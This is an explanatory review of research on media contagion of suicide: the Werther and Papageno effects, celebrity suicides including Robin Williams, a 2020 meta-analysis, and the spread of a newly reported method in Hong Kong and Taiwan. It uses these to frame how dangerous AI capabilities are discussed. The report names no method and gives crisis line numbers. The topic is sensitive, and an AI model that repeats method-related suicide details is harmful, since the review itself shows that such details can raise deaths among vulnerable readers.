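# Media contagion research on suicide and mass shootings as a model for discussing dangerous capabilities

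## The comparison and the ideas behind it

Media contagion is a suspected effect in which a news story or work of fiction about a suicide or mass shooting leads a few people in its audience to do something similar. Sociologists have looked for the effect in death records since the 1970s, and editors in many countries follow voluntary rules on what such stories should leave out. Dangerous capabilities are things an AI system or a biological technique can do that could help cause mass harm. People who write about them face the similar question of whether a paper or article about one can prompt someone to seek it.

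Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans free on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

The comparison is appealing because suicide researchers have decades of data, while the debate over dangerous capabilities has very little. But it could also mislead, because a person in despair who reads about a death is in a different position from a person who wants a weapon and reads about a technique. A rule that works for one may do nothing about the other. How far the lessons carry over depends on whether and how imitation occurs, and on how researchers distinguish it from coincidence.

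### Contagion and clustering

Contagion means that one event makes similar events more likely soon afterward because people hear about it. Clustering means only that events occur close together in time, which can result from contagion, a shared cause, or chance.

The standard definition of a suicide cluster includes a comparison. *Background and Rationale* (Ballesteros, Ivey-Stephenson et al., 2024), the opening report of a guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines a cluster as a group of suicides or attempts closer together in time, space or both than one would normally expect in a community. A point cluster happens in one place, such as a school or a hospital. A mass cluster spreads over a wide area within a short period, and is the kind people usually mean when they blame the news. Clusters are rare, accounting for an estimated 1 to 2 percent of teenage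 suicides in the United States.

Chance produces more clusters than most people would guess. Suppose a county averages two suicides a month. If the deaths are unrelated, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more in any given month is about 5 percent. The county will see such a month roughly once every year and a half. In any given month, about five out of a hundred such counties will have one, and people in each of them will look for a link between the deaths.

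*CDC Guidance for Community Assessment and Investigation of Suspected Suicide Clusters* (Trinh, Ivey-Stephenson and colleagues, 2024) suggests this calculation to health departments as one of several checks. Investigators choose a reference period, which can be the same weeks or months of earlier years, since suicide varies with the seasons. They then calculate how improbable the new count is against that baseline. With few cases the test may miss a real increase, and Ballesteros and colleagues add that the field has no standard test for "more than expected".

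A count that exceeds the baseline makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish contagion. In *Teenage suicide cluster formation and contagion*, Johansson, Lindqvist and Eriksson (2006) therefore distinguish a "statistical" cluster, which is a significant rise in the numbers whatever its cause, from a "contagious" one. Much of the literature has been less careful. In *Suicide Contagion*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014) reviewed 340 publications and found that 20.3 percent used "contagion" to mean clustering, while another 11.2 percent gave no clear definition. They call the usual inference circular because researchers cite the closeness of the deaths as evidence of contagion when that closeness is what needs explaining. A few studies in their review traced clusters to other causes, such as a badly managed institution or the local economy.

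Cheng and colleagues concluded that no one could yet tell from the data whether suicide truly passes from person to person. They based this on a literature search from April 2013, and they examined the concept of contagion without trying to measure how news affects its audience.

Influence between friends is also hard to measure because people tend to befriend others who already resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight for the same reason. An observer who knows only about the friendship and the weight gain might conclude that one student influenced the other. Friends also share surroundings, which can affect both of them at once. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded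 in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that, without strong assumptions, even good observational data cannot separate influence from prior resemblance. The problem is worst for clusters inside a school or an online community, and it would be just as bad for a claim that members of an extremist forum got their interest in a weapon from one another.

Contagion is somewhat easier to identify in studies of mass media, because most readers of a national newspaper do not know each other and the date of a story rarely depends on their state of mind. Even so, a recession might increase both suicides and stories about them. Researchers therefore have to estimate what would have happened without the story, using earlier years, say, or places it did not reach. One common design, the interrupted time series, compares the figures after an event with the trend before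 it. Researchers often give the result as a rate ratio, the rate of events after a report divided by the rate expected without it, as in the 2020 meta-analysis of celebrity suicides. A ratio of 1.13 means the rate was 13 percent higher than expected. The expected rate is an estimate, and a researcher who sets it too low can find contagion where there was none.

### The Werther and Papageno effects

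The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after news coverage or fictional portrayals of suicide. It is named after the hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), who dies by suicide over a hopeless love. Contemporaries believed that some readers had imitated him. Phillips made the name a scientific term in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974).

The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who coped with a crisis. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, took the name from a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute*. Papageno becomes suicidal when he fears he has lost his beloved, until three boys show him other ways of coping.

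The surviving evidence for the eighteenth-century epidemic consists of individual cases, and nobody kept the statistics that would show a general rise. Phillips, who had better data, compared suicide counts with newspaper stories in Britain and the United States between 1947 and 1968 and found that suicides increased immediately after a publicised death. The increase was larger when a story received more publicity, and it occurred mainly in the area where the story ran. These two findings strengthen his case because other causes, such as a recession or a cold winter, would not obviously produce an increase that matched a newspaper's circulation.

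Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues asked which kinds of story about suicide did harm and which might help. They collected 497 Austrian newspaper items on suicide from the first half of 2005 and, for each one, compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in an earlier week. They skipped the seven days just before publication because television or the internet might already have carried the news. Repeated reports of the same suicide were associated with increases in the suicide rate, while stories about people who had thought of suicide but not acted on it were associated with decreases. More surprisingly, articles built around expert opinion or statistics were also associated with increases, so articles with a sober tone or expert sources were not necessarily safe. The associations were weak (the correlation for repeated reporting was 0.12), and the data describe regions,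 so nobody knows whether the people who died had read the articles.

Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' *Is the narrative the message* defines both effects as changes in numbers across a population, so neither term can explain why a particular person died.

The Werther effect has far more studies behind it. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, classified 98 original studies: 69 found a harmful influence, 16 found none, nine had mixed results and four found protection. Those four concerned newspaper strikes or the arrival of reporting guidelines, so they are evidence that less coverage, or more careful coverage, may save lives, which is a separate claim from the one that stories of coping do. The tally also counts weak and strong studies equally, and journals may be more likely to publish studies that find a rise in suicides than studies that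 find no change. As early as 1897, Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, accepted that some people are open to suggestion but did not think imitation was common enough to change a country's suicide rate.

### Bostrom's information hazards

The term "Werther effect" refers to an outcome but doesn't specify which part of a report caused it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides a vocabulary for describing that part. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by their effects and partly by "mode" of transfer, the form in which information passes from one person to another. Five of the six modes have a plausible counterpart in news about suicide.

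| Mode | Bostrom's definition, in brief | Feature of a suicide report |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data create a risk if they spread | Detail about the method |
| Idea hazard | A general idea creates a risk if it spreads, even without detailed specifications | News of a new method |
| Attention hazard | Drawing attention to potent ideas or data raises the risk, even when they are already known | The same death on the front page day after day |
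| Template hazard | A template allows distinctive ways of passing on information, and so creates a risk | A role model who died by suicide |
| Signaling hazard | Words or actions indirectly reveal a hidden quality of the sender, and this creates a risk | None |
| Evocation hazard | The manner of presentation can activate undesirable mental states | Vivid telling |

Bostrom makes one of these connections himself. He cites the Werther effect as an example of a "role model hazard", which he classifies by effect, and says that a bad role model can pose a template hazard. The other four connections are this report's interpretation and do not appear in his paper.

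In his examples, the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is data, while the thought that a fission reaction could power a bomb is an idea. That idea may be enough for a suitably prepared developer, who can work out the details. Demonstrating that something is possible can have the same effect. News that someone has died by an unfamiliar method resembles such a demonstration, and a description of how the person did it adds a data hazard.

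The attention hazard matters most for the common defence that "it was public anyway". Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to choose from, most of them poor, and Bostrom argues that discussing the potent ones shortens the search. If defenders speak mainly of viruses, an enemy may infer that viruses are worth investigating. Similarly, nearly all adults already know that suicide exists, but a week of front-page coverage keeps it in their minds. The Austrian data loosely fit this reading, since repeated coverage of one case was associated with increases in suicides, while the number of suicide articles on a given day was not. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because people take secrecy as a sign that the information is valuable.

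Evocation concerns wording and style. A vivid account can stir a reader when a dry account of the same facts would not, so guidelines for journalists recommend restraint. The signaling hazard has no natural counterpart in the comparison, because it depends on what a message reveals about its sender. In Bostrom's example, able researchers may avoid an important topic because it has attracted cranks and the researchers fear for their reputations.

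None of this is evidence that any of the hazards is large. Bostrom says he aims to catalogue ways information can do harm, and he doesn't assess how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of openness. The vocabulary has still caught on among people who worry about AI. LessWrong, a forum where many of them write, has a page on information hazards, which includes a warning that controlling information too tightly is also dangerous.

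### Three questions for each case

In the 1960s the psychologist Ladd Wheeler gave a strict account of who imitates, which Cheng and colleagues summarise. He argued that behavioural contagion requires a person who is already inclined to do something but is held back by inner restraints until they see someone else do it and go unpunished. On this view, most of the audience is not susceptible. Domaradzki describes two ideas about who responds. People may identify with someone of their own age and sex, or with someone famous whom they admire. For a dangerous capability, the susceptible readers are those who want to do mass harm or could come to want it. There must be far fewer of them than there are people in despair, but even a few can matter when a single act could kill thousands. Some may be organised groups or governments, which a theory about inner restraint does not fit well.

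A media report may give a reader an idea, a method or a motive. Nearly every adult already knows that suicide is possible, so a report of one is more likely to affect the reader's motive, by weakening a restraint, or the choice of method. A would-be attacker may already have a strong motive but lack the technical knowledge. This difference determines which precautions are worth copying. Leaving out a name and photograph is meant for readers who want to be famous, and withholding a laboratory procedure is meant for readers who need one, so neither precaution can replace the other.

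The two fields differ most in how easily researchers can detect an effect. The random spread of a Poisson count is about the square root of the count. By a rough calculation, researchers need about 240 expected events for a 13 percent rise to equal twice that spread, even if they know the baseline perfectly. Real counts vary more than the formula allows, so real studies need more data. Ballesteros and colleagues put suicides in the United States at approximately 48,000 in 2021, or some 130 a day, so the country reaches 240 in about two days. An attack of a kind that happens once a year would need 240 years. For events that rare, researchers have to rely on what attackers wrote and read, or on experiments that test whether people perform a task better with the information than without it. An attacker's notes can show that he read a warning, but they seldom show what he would have done if he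 had not.

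## Celebrity suicides and the deaths that follow

To measure the effect of a newspaper story, Phillips needed to estimate how many suicides there would have been without it. For each month in which a suicide made the front page, he averaged the number of suicides in the same month one year earlier and one year later. If a country had 1,500 suicides the September before the story and 1,600 the September after, he would expect 1,550 in the September of the story. Using the same month each year controls for seasonal variation, and averaging the years on either side adjusts for a steady rise or fall.

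Two neighbouring years are a weak basis for Phillips's estimate, and his method cannot separate the effect of a story from that of a recession. A later analysis extended his series to 1977, allowed for season, unemployment and war, and found no significant link between the national suicide rate and front-page stories about prominent suicides in general. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), the main meta-analysis of this literature, rates Phillips's study at serious risk of bias.

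Television allowed a more precise test, because researchers knew the evening of each broadcast and could count deaths by the day. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, found that American suicides rose after heavily publicised stories on the evening news but not before them, as imitation would predict. The effect probably lasted no more than ten days. In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Carstensen counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the week after 38 national broadcasts between 1973 and 1979, against an expected 1,555. The excess of 111, or 7 percent, was larger when more networks carried the story. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Link Rise in Teen Suicides to TV Programs*, there was no increase after 14 of the 38 broadcasts, compared with the 19 or so expected by chance alone.

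The teenage finding did not hold over a longer period. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* (Kessler, Downey and Milavsky, 1988) extended the data to 1984 and found no significant association overall. Teenage suicides rose after these newscasts up to 1980 but fell after them from 1981, and the difference between the two periods was significant. *Network television news stories about suicide* (Kessler, Downey and Stipp, 1989) examined every suicide story on network news from 1973 to 1984 and found no reliable link with adult suicides at any time.

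That reversal is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to imitate whatever is on the news. Perhaps the coverage or the audience changed around 1981, or the early rise was partly luck. But Kessler and colleagues counted suicide stories of every kind, so their result doesn't show whether a famous person's death has an effect that other stories lack.

### The death of Robin Williams

The American actor and comedian Robin Williams died by suicide on August 11, 2014, at age 63. News media around the world covered his death, and because several countries keep monthly death counts, researchers could check whether suicides rose afterward in each of them.

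*Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) fitted a time-series model to monthly US suicide counts from January 1999 to July 2014 and projected the trend and seasonal pattern forward. The model predicted 16,849 suicides from August to December 2014, but there were 18,690, an excess of 1,841. The paper reports a 9.85 percent increase, which is the excess divided by the observed deaths. Dividing by the expected deaths, as in a rate ratio, gives an increase of 10.9 percent.

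Three findings make Williams's death a plausible cause. The excess began in the month he died. Deaths by the method he used were 32.3 percent above the forecast and made up about three quarters of the excess, while deaths by all other methods together were only 3.1 percent above the forecast. Fink and colleagues also ran the same forecast for the last five months of 2013, when nothing comparable had happened, and it matched the real counts well.

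The length of the increase is harder to explain. Most earlier studies assumed an effect of about four weeks, but here the excess was larger in September (586) than in August (417), and the counts stayed near the top of the model's prediction range throughout 2015. Fink and colleagues also tried Phillips's averaging method on August 2014, which raised the expected count from 3,586 to 3,746 and cut the excess from 417 to 257. They regard this as an error in the older method, and they would be right if the effect of Williams's death lingered and inflated the 2015 count used in the average. But if something else had begun to push up American suicides in mid-2014, Phillips's average would partly adjust for it, while the forecast would leave all of it in the excess attributed to Williams's death.

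Suicides also rose in Canada and Australia, which is evidence against a purely American cause. *Suicide Mortality in Canada after the Death of Robin Williams* (2019) used the same kind of model and estimated a 16 percent increase over the same five months. August 2014 had more suicides than any other month in Canada from 2010 to 2015, and deaths by Williams's method were again high. In Australia the five-month increase was 11 percent, largely among men aged 30 to 64 and people who used the same method.

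England and Wales are the exception. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, observed 2,051 suicides from August to December 2014, 5 percent more than the 1,949 they expected. The total was within their model's prediction range, so they report no significant excess. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it may sound, because the prediction range for October alone was 355 to 435, roughly 10 percent either side of the middle. An increase as large as the American one would have been difficult to see in a single month. They also report a P value of 0.0001 on a check of the model's leftover errors and treat it as a pass. A value that low would ordinarily mean the model fits badly, though it may be a misprint.

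Pitman and colleagues offer several explanations, which they call speculative. Williams may have mattered less to British audiences, since his 1993 film *Mrs Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per head in the UK against $0.84 in the United States and Canada. Middle-aged men may have had better access to help, which would fit the finding that only people in their forties had fewer deaths than expected. Coroners may have recorded some suicides as something else. British reporting may have been more restrained, but journalists harshly criticised their colleagues' coverage at the time, and nobody had analysed the content of that coverage.

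Restrained reporting doesn't explain the differences between the other countries either. *Media coverage of Robin Williams’ suicide in the United States* (Carmichael and Whitley, 2019) examined stories from ten American newspapers, and Pitman and colleagues describe adherence to reporting guidelines there as only moderate. In Canada and Australia, campaigners had worked with journalists to improve coverage, apparently with success. The Australian researchers had predicted no increase in suicides because local reports had mostly followed the guidelines. Yet suicides rose by about as much in Australia as in the United States, and by more in Canada. Readers in both countries could see American coverage and social media, so the comparison is a poor test of the guidelines, and there are better tests elsewhere. It suggests, though, that careful reporting by a country's own newspapers may not be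 enough to prevent an increase when the person is world famous.

### A model of the spread

The studies of Williams's death estimate how many people died and leave open how the effect spread. Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, adapted a model of the kind epidemiologists use for infections. It divides the American population into people who are not thinking of suicide and people who are, and adds a third group for those who have died and whose deaths still affect the living. People move between the groups partly for reasons unrelated to contagion, at fixed rates. Three further rates represent contagion:

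- the rate at which the memory of people who have died leads others to begin thinking of suicide;
- the rate at which contact with people who are thinking of suicide leads others to do so;
- the rate at which the memory of people who have died leads those already thinking of suicide to die by it.

Shaman and colleagues estimated these rates from calls to the national crisis line and from death records. After Williams's death, the first rate rose more than a thousandfold, the second about tenfold and the third about threefold. They did the same for June 2018, when two celebrities died three days apart, and found increases about half as large in the first and third rates. In both cases all three rates returned to normal within two weeks, but the number of people thinking of suicide stayed high for longer. This could explain part of the long excess of American suicides, because people affected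 by the news in August might die in September or later.

The model cannot show that contagion occurred, because Shaman and colleagues built contagion into it. They held every other rate constant, so any surge in deaths or calls had to appear as a change in one of the three contagion rates. They also assumed that 10 percent of all suicides come from contagion in normal times. That figure is from near the top of a range for youth suicides in clusters, and they acknowledge that clustering and contagion differ. The exact timing is uncertain because they interpolated weekly deaths from monthly totals. Calls to a crisis line may also rise simply because news stories print its number. The thousandfold increase was in one parameter that started very low, and the number of people at risk did not grow nearly as much.

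### The 2020 meta-analysis

A single famous death can coincide with another change, so the average over many deaths is better evidence. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues screened 1,496 records and kept 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news reports, with a follow-up of at most two months. They rated 20 of these as having a moderate risk of bias and 11 as having a serious risk, and based their main estimates on those 20.

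| Comparison | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | Heterogeneity (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides after reports of a celebrity's suicide | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 | 83.5% |
| Suicides by the method the celebrity used | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 | 72.1% |
| All suicides, for each extra article about suicide of any kind | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 | 0.02% |

In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a rate ratio of 1.13 means 130 more deaths in the four weeks or so after the news, with an interval that ranges from 80 to 180. The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) does the same calculation for the UK, which had 542 suicides a month in 2018, and gets about 70 extra deaths.

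The interval describes the average over the cases in the 14 studies, so it isn't a forecast for the next celebrity suicide. Those cases differ a great deal. I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what random error would produce, is very high at 83.5 percent, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say there is no single true effect. Studies of entertainers gave an average of 1.17, or 170 extra deaths in the example, while studies of other celebrities gave 1.08, or 80.

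They suggest that entertainers have more influence because the public knows them better. But the difference may also come from how researchers choose cases. Studies of one celebrity also averaged a rate ratio of 1.17, compared with 1.08 for studies of several, and researchers may choose a single case because suicides visibly rose after it. The two distinctions overlap too much for the meta-analysis to separate them. A study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan, with no such obvious selection, had a rate ratio of only 1.05.

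Publication bias could exaggerate the average further. Egger's test checks whether less precise studies report systematically larger effects than precise ones, as they would if small studies that found no effect went unpublished. For the 14 celebrity studies, the test was significant (P = 0.01), and fewer studies than expected found little or no effect. This pattern can have other causes, but if null results are missing, 1.13 is too high. Three of the 14 studies concern Robin Williams, and including only the best of the three lowers the estimate to 1.10 (1.06 to 1.15). The study of England and Wales was published too late to be included.

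None of the 31 studies was at low risk of bias, mainly because none could fully rule out other causes of a change in suicides. Adding the studies at serious risk of bias still gives 1.10, so the result does not depend on one choice of studies. An average increase of between 5 and 15 percent seems a fair reading, with more room for error on the low side than the published interval implies.

### Why an older count found so little

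An earlier review by the sociologist Steven Stack appears to contradict this. According to Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, he combined findings from 55 studies in 2005, and only 36 percent of them showed a Werther effect. In Domaradzki's later tally, by contrast, most studies found harm. Both reviews count how often researchers found an effect, but neither measures how large the effects were. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, who include Stack, object that the 2005 review had no clear rules for including studies, ignored their quality, may have counted the same data more than once and recorded only whether suicides had increased.

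In *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, Fu and Chan (2013) searched the archives of major South Korean media for every suicide of an entertainer between 2003 and 2009, to avoid hand-picking cases. They found thirteen, three of them within a single week, and grouped the thirteen into eleven incidents. Only three incidents preceded a significant rise in suicides. This makes the effect look like the exception, but a simple count of significant results can hide a lot.

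But their estimates for all eleven incidents, including those that were not statistically significant, average about 25 extra suicides in the first week. South Korea then had some 235 suicides a week, so this is an increase of roughly 11 percent, close to the meta-analysis's estimate. Most of the increase comes from the week with three deaths, which was followed by an estimated 149 extra suicides. Without that incident, the average increase is about 5 percent. Seven of the eleven estimates were above zero, and most were too uncertain to be statistically significant individually.

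Fu and Chan thought that sparse coverage might explain why some incidents weren't followed by a significant rise in suicides, but it can't explain all of them. Two of these incidents had more than 2,000 news stories each in the following week, while the two single deaths that did precede a rise had about 700 and 1,400. The amount of publicity is evidently a poor guide to what will follow any one death.

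The estimate for general reporting also needs care, because it is an increase of 0.2 percent per article and articles are frequent. One of the Taiwanese studies behind it counted 5,088 reports in 975 days, about five a day. If the effect multiplies from one article to the next, a day with ten more articles than usual would have 2 percent more suicides, with an interval from 3 percent fewer to 8 percent more. That range is compatible with no effect or a modest one. Four of the five studies come from Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the fifth is the 1989 television study by Kessler and colleagues. All five combine stories that might do harm with stories that might help, so their effects could cancel out.

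Even so, the contrast with celebrity deaths is the most useful result for an editor, since it gives no reason to avoid the subject of suicide altogether. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a 2026 review, lists 14 common recommendations, including particular caution with celebrities.

### Identification, normalisation and method

Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues propose three ways a report could lead to further deaths. A reader may identify with the person who died. Repeated coverage may make suicide seem a normal response to trouble. Information about the method may affect what someone already considering suicide does next.

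The best evidence for identification comes from which groups are most affected. Yi, Hwang and colleagues (2019), in *Age and sex subgroups vulnerable to copycat suicide*, studied ten celebrity suicides in South Korea and found the largest relative increase among women in their twenties, whose suicides rose to 2.31 times the expected number. In most cases, people within five years of the celebrity's age were more affected than everyone else, and women responded more strongly to the deaths of women. The researchers report no increase after six celebrities died of illness or in accidents, but they don't print the figures. If that is right, grief for a famous person is not enough to produce the effect. The increases they found after the suicides may be overestimated, because they counted deaths over a different number of days for each celebrity, using an earlier model of how long the effect lasted.

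Williams's case fits the identification explanation less well. Fink and colleagues describe the excess suicides as concentrated among men close to his age, but in their figures the largest relative increases were among people aged 12 to 19 (about 21 percent) and 30 to 44 (about 15 percent), compared with about 9 percent among those aged 60 and over, his own age group. People who grew up with his films may have felt closer to him than people his own age did, but this is a guess made after seeing the figures.

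Method information has the clearest numerical support, in the estimate of 1.30. The rise in total suicides is evidence that this increase does not come only from people who would have died anyway by a different method. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 monthly deaths in the example are by the celebrity's method. A 30 percent increase adds 90 deaths. If all 90 people had switched methods, deaths by other methods would fall by 90 and the total would stay at 1,000. Instead, the total rises by 130, so deaths by other methods rise by 40, or about 6 percent. The two estimates come from overlapping but different sets of studies, so this calculation is only a rough check.

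Most adults had already heard of the method Williams used, so the reports could not have taught them much. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that coverage makes a method come to mind more easily, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. They excluded studies of methods that were new or rare when the reports began, and in those cases readers may have learned about the method from the coverage.

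Normalisation is the hardest of the three to test with death records, because it would raise suicides by every method and in every group, as a recession might. Studies of individuals give some indirect support. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite research in which media stories worsened mood and increased suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had considered suicide before. They also cite an American survey in which 4 percent of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Even a small effect on each of these people could produce the numbers in the meta-analysis.

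All three mechanisms may work differently online, where a reader can see the same death reported dozens of times in a day, alongside strangers' comments. The studies in the meta-analysis covered newspapers, television or a mixture of media, so they can't isolate the effect of social media. The limited evidence available concerns searches and posts. Fink and colleagues note that, after Williams died, other researchers found more posts on a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and a more negative and anxious tone. On the day in 2020 when details of the British television presenter Caroline Flack's death came out, visits to the Wikipedia page on the method rose sixfold, according to the University of Bristol. Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues (2024), in *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication*, found that American searches for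 websites that promote suicide peaked in the week of one prominent news story and stayed high for six months. They advise journalists not to name such sites, even in a story that condemns them.

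## What happens when a new suicide method is reported

Most of the celebrities' deaths involved methods the public already knew about. News of an unfamiliar method is a closer parallel to publicising a new capability, because it gives readers an option few had considered.

The best-documented case began in Hong Kong in November 1998, when local newspapers described in detail one woman's death by a method that hardly anyone there had used. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014) used death records to trace what followed in *Regional Changes in … Suicide Rates in East/Southeast Asia*. The international codes for causes of death have no separate entry for the method, so the study counted a slightly broader category. In 2010 the method made up 99 percent of the suicides in that category in Hong Kong and 85 percent in Taiwan. The study's figures also include deaths of undetermined intent, many of which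 are probably suicides.

| Year | Hong Kong, deaths by the method | Share of all suicides | Taiwan, deaths by the method | Share of all suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 3 | 0.4% | 13 | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0 | 0.0% | 12 | 0.5% |
| 1997 | 1 | 0.1% | 15 | 0.6% |
| 1998 | 21 | 2.2% | 32 | 1.1% |
| 1999 | 149 | 15.1% | 68 | 2.3% |
| 2000 | 179 | 17.9% | 88 | 2.8% |
| 2001 | 257 | 24.2% | 259 | 7.2% |
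| 2002 | 277 | 24.4% | 773 | 19.5% |
| 2003 | 325 | 25.6% | 660 | 16.4% |
| 2004 | 228 | 20.7% | 847 | 20.2% |
| 2005 | 217 | 18.9% | 1,338 | 27.0% |
| 2006 | 165 | 16.9% | 1,576 | 31.2% |
| 2007 | 143 | 15.3% | 1,213 | 26.6% |
| 2008 | 167 | 16.5% | 1,268 | 27.5% |
| 2009 | 181 | 17.7% | 1,271 | 27.7% |
| 2010 | 138 | 13.9% | 1,232 | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 101 | 13.4% | 957 | 24.1% |

The method's rise in Taiwan followed Hong Kong's by about two years, and it reached a higher share of suicides there. The two places use the same written characters, so Taiwanese readers could follow the Hong Kong press. In Japan and South Korea, where people read other languages, the increase began only in 2003 and 2008, respectively. We would expect this order if the method spread through news. Singapore fits less well, because many people there read Chinese but the method accounted for only 4.9 percent of suicides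 in 2011.

### Whether the press caused the spread

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Media Reporting on the Emergence of … Suicide in Taiwan*, searched two of Taiwan's three main newspapers from 1998 to 2002. They found 334 items about suicides by the new method and 5,253 about suicides by other methods. Each item about the new method was associated with 16 percent more deaths by that method the next day (95% confidence interval 7 to 26 percent), after adjusting for longer trends and the day of the week. Items about other methods had no such association. None of the suicide stories made the front page, and no celebrity's death had started the trend.

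Deaths also influenced coverage. Each death by the new method was associated with 31 percent more news about it the next day, compared with 4 percent for other methods, presumably because editors found the new method more newsworthy. Deaths and coverage could therefore have increased each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the increase in deaths the newspapers caused. Coverage per death peaked in February 2002 and deaths peaked in June, but deaths stayed high after coverage declined. Chen and colleagues think use of the method had become self-sustaining, because by then nearly everyone had heard of it.

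Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, studied four Hong Kong newspapers from September 1998 to the end of 2005 and got a different result. In their model, each article or death can raise the rate of later ones, and the branching ratio is the average number of further events that one event directly sets off. They estimated 0.56 deaths for each article about the new method and 0.50 for each article about other methods, so novelty made little difference. They suggest that Hong Kong's newspapers covered suicide so heavily and sensationally that even stories about familiar methods had an effect.

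These estimates are hard to accept at face value. The newspapers ran about 1,460 articles on the new method, so a ratio of 0.56 implies that the articles directly triggered about 820 of the 1,380 deaths by that method. In the model, deaths also had no effect on later coverage, even though newspapers can report deaths only after they happen. The dates may be part of the problem, because about a fifth of the deaths had no exact date and the researchers assigned each of these a random day within the likely period. Some deaths could therefore appear to follow the articles about them.

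Survivors provide more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues cite interviews in Taiwan in which 87 percent of people who survived an attempt by the method said media reports had contributed to their choice of it. *The Evolution of the Epidemic of … Suicide in Taiwan* (Chang, Gunnell and colleagues, 2010) cites a Hong Kong study in which nearly all survivors had learned of the method from a newspaper. These answers concern the choice of method and don't show whether the person would have attempted suicide anyway.

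Publicity did not always have this effect. In 1994 Taiwanese media reported for about a week on two teenage girls who had died together by the same method, but the method did not spread. Chen and colleagues suggest that the headlines focused on who the girls were, and that readers may be less likely to imitate people whom society treats as outsiders. Both explanations are guesses about a single case. Researchers study the methods that spread, and many others may have appeared in the news without spreading. Hong Kong's experience is therefore a poor guide to how often reporting a new method has this effect.

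### Recession, availability and the internet

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 is the obvious alternative explanation in Hong Kong. Property prices fell until 2003, leaving many owners with homes worth less than their mortgages. Cheng, Chen and Yip found that lower prices were associated with more suicides, by the new method and by others. They also cite evidence that people who died by the new method were more likely to have unmanageable debts than others who died by suicide.

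A recession could explain why more people were suicidal, but it does not easily explain why they chose this method. The crisis also raised suicide rates in Japan and South Korea, where the method became common only several years later. Chang, Chen and colleagues report that the method's rise and fall in Taiwan did not seem to follow the economy.

They also found no evidence that the means had quickly become easier to obtain, so availability is unlikely to explain the sudden increase, though it may have affected where the method became common. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2007 the method accounted for 36 percent of male suicides in Taiwan's most urban townships, compared with 19 percent in the most rural. City residents had easier access to the means, but they also saw more news. In 2000, 66 percent of households in Taipei regularly read newspapers, compared with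 37 percent in rural Nantou County. The method had no single place of origin within Taiwan, which suggests that people learned of it more from mass media than from their neighbours.

The internet's influence is harder to separate from that of the press, because the internet carried newspaper stories as well as private discussion. The first person to die by the method in Taiwan had reportedly read about it on a Hong Kong newspaper's website. Neither press study measured what people read or wrote online, so websites and forums may account for part of the effect attributed to newspapers. Websites and forums may also have kept spreading knowledge of the method after Taiwanese press coverage declined in 2002.

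### Added deaths or a change of method

As with the celebrity suicides, the question is whether deaths by other methods fell by as much as deaths by the new one rose.

In Hong Kong, whether the new method replaced other methods or added to total suicides depends on the years compared. Dividing the deaths in the table by their share of all suicides gives the approximate total for each year. Between 1998 and 2001, annual deaths by the new method rose by 236 while deaths by all other methods fell by roughly 130, so more than half of the increase could have replaced deaths by other methods. But by 2003, deaths by other methods were back near their 1998 level, and the total was about 300 higher than in 1998. The later increase came during the worst of the property slump, which may have raised suicides by every method.

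Taiwan shows less sign of replacement. The same calculation gives a rise of about 1,900 in annual suicides between 2000 and 2006, nearly 1,500 by the new method and the rest by other methods. But Taiwan's suicide rate had been climbing since 1992, and Thomas, Chang and Gunnell (2011), in *Suicide epidemics*, found no change in that trend when the new method arrived. The increase in suicides by other methods had levelled off in about 1997. The new method may have added deaths just as the total would otherwise have stopped rising, or people may have used it instead of other methods.

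Thomas and colleagues consider replacement the less likely explanation because the levelling off came two years before the new method took hold. For men, though, the confidence interval for the date of the levelling off runs from 1995 to 2005, which is too wide to establish which came first. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues argue more convincingly that many people who died by the new method would not otherwise have died by suicide, because they differed in age, sex and place of residence from those who died by other methods. Even replacement can add deaths if some people switch from methods they would have been more likely to survive.

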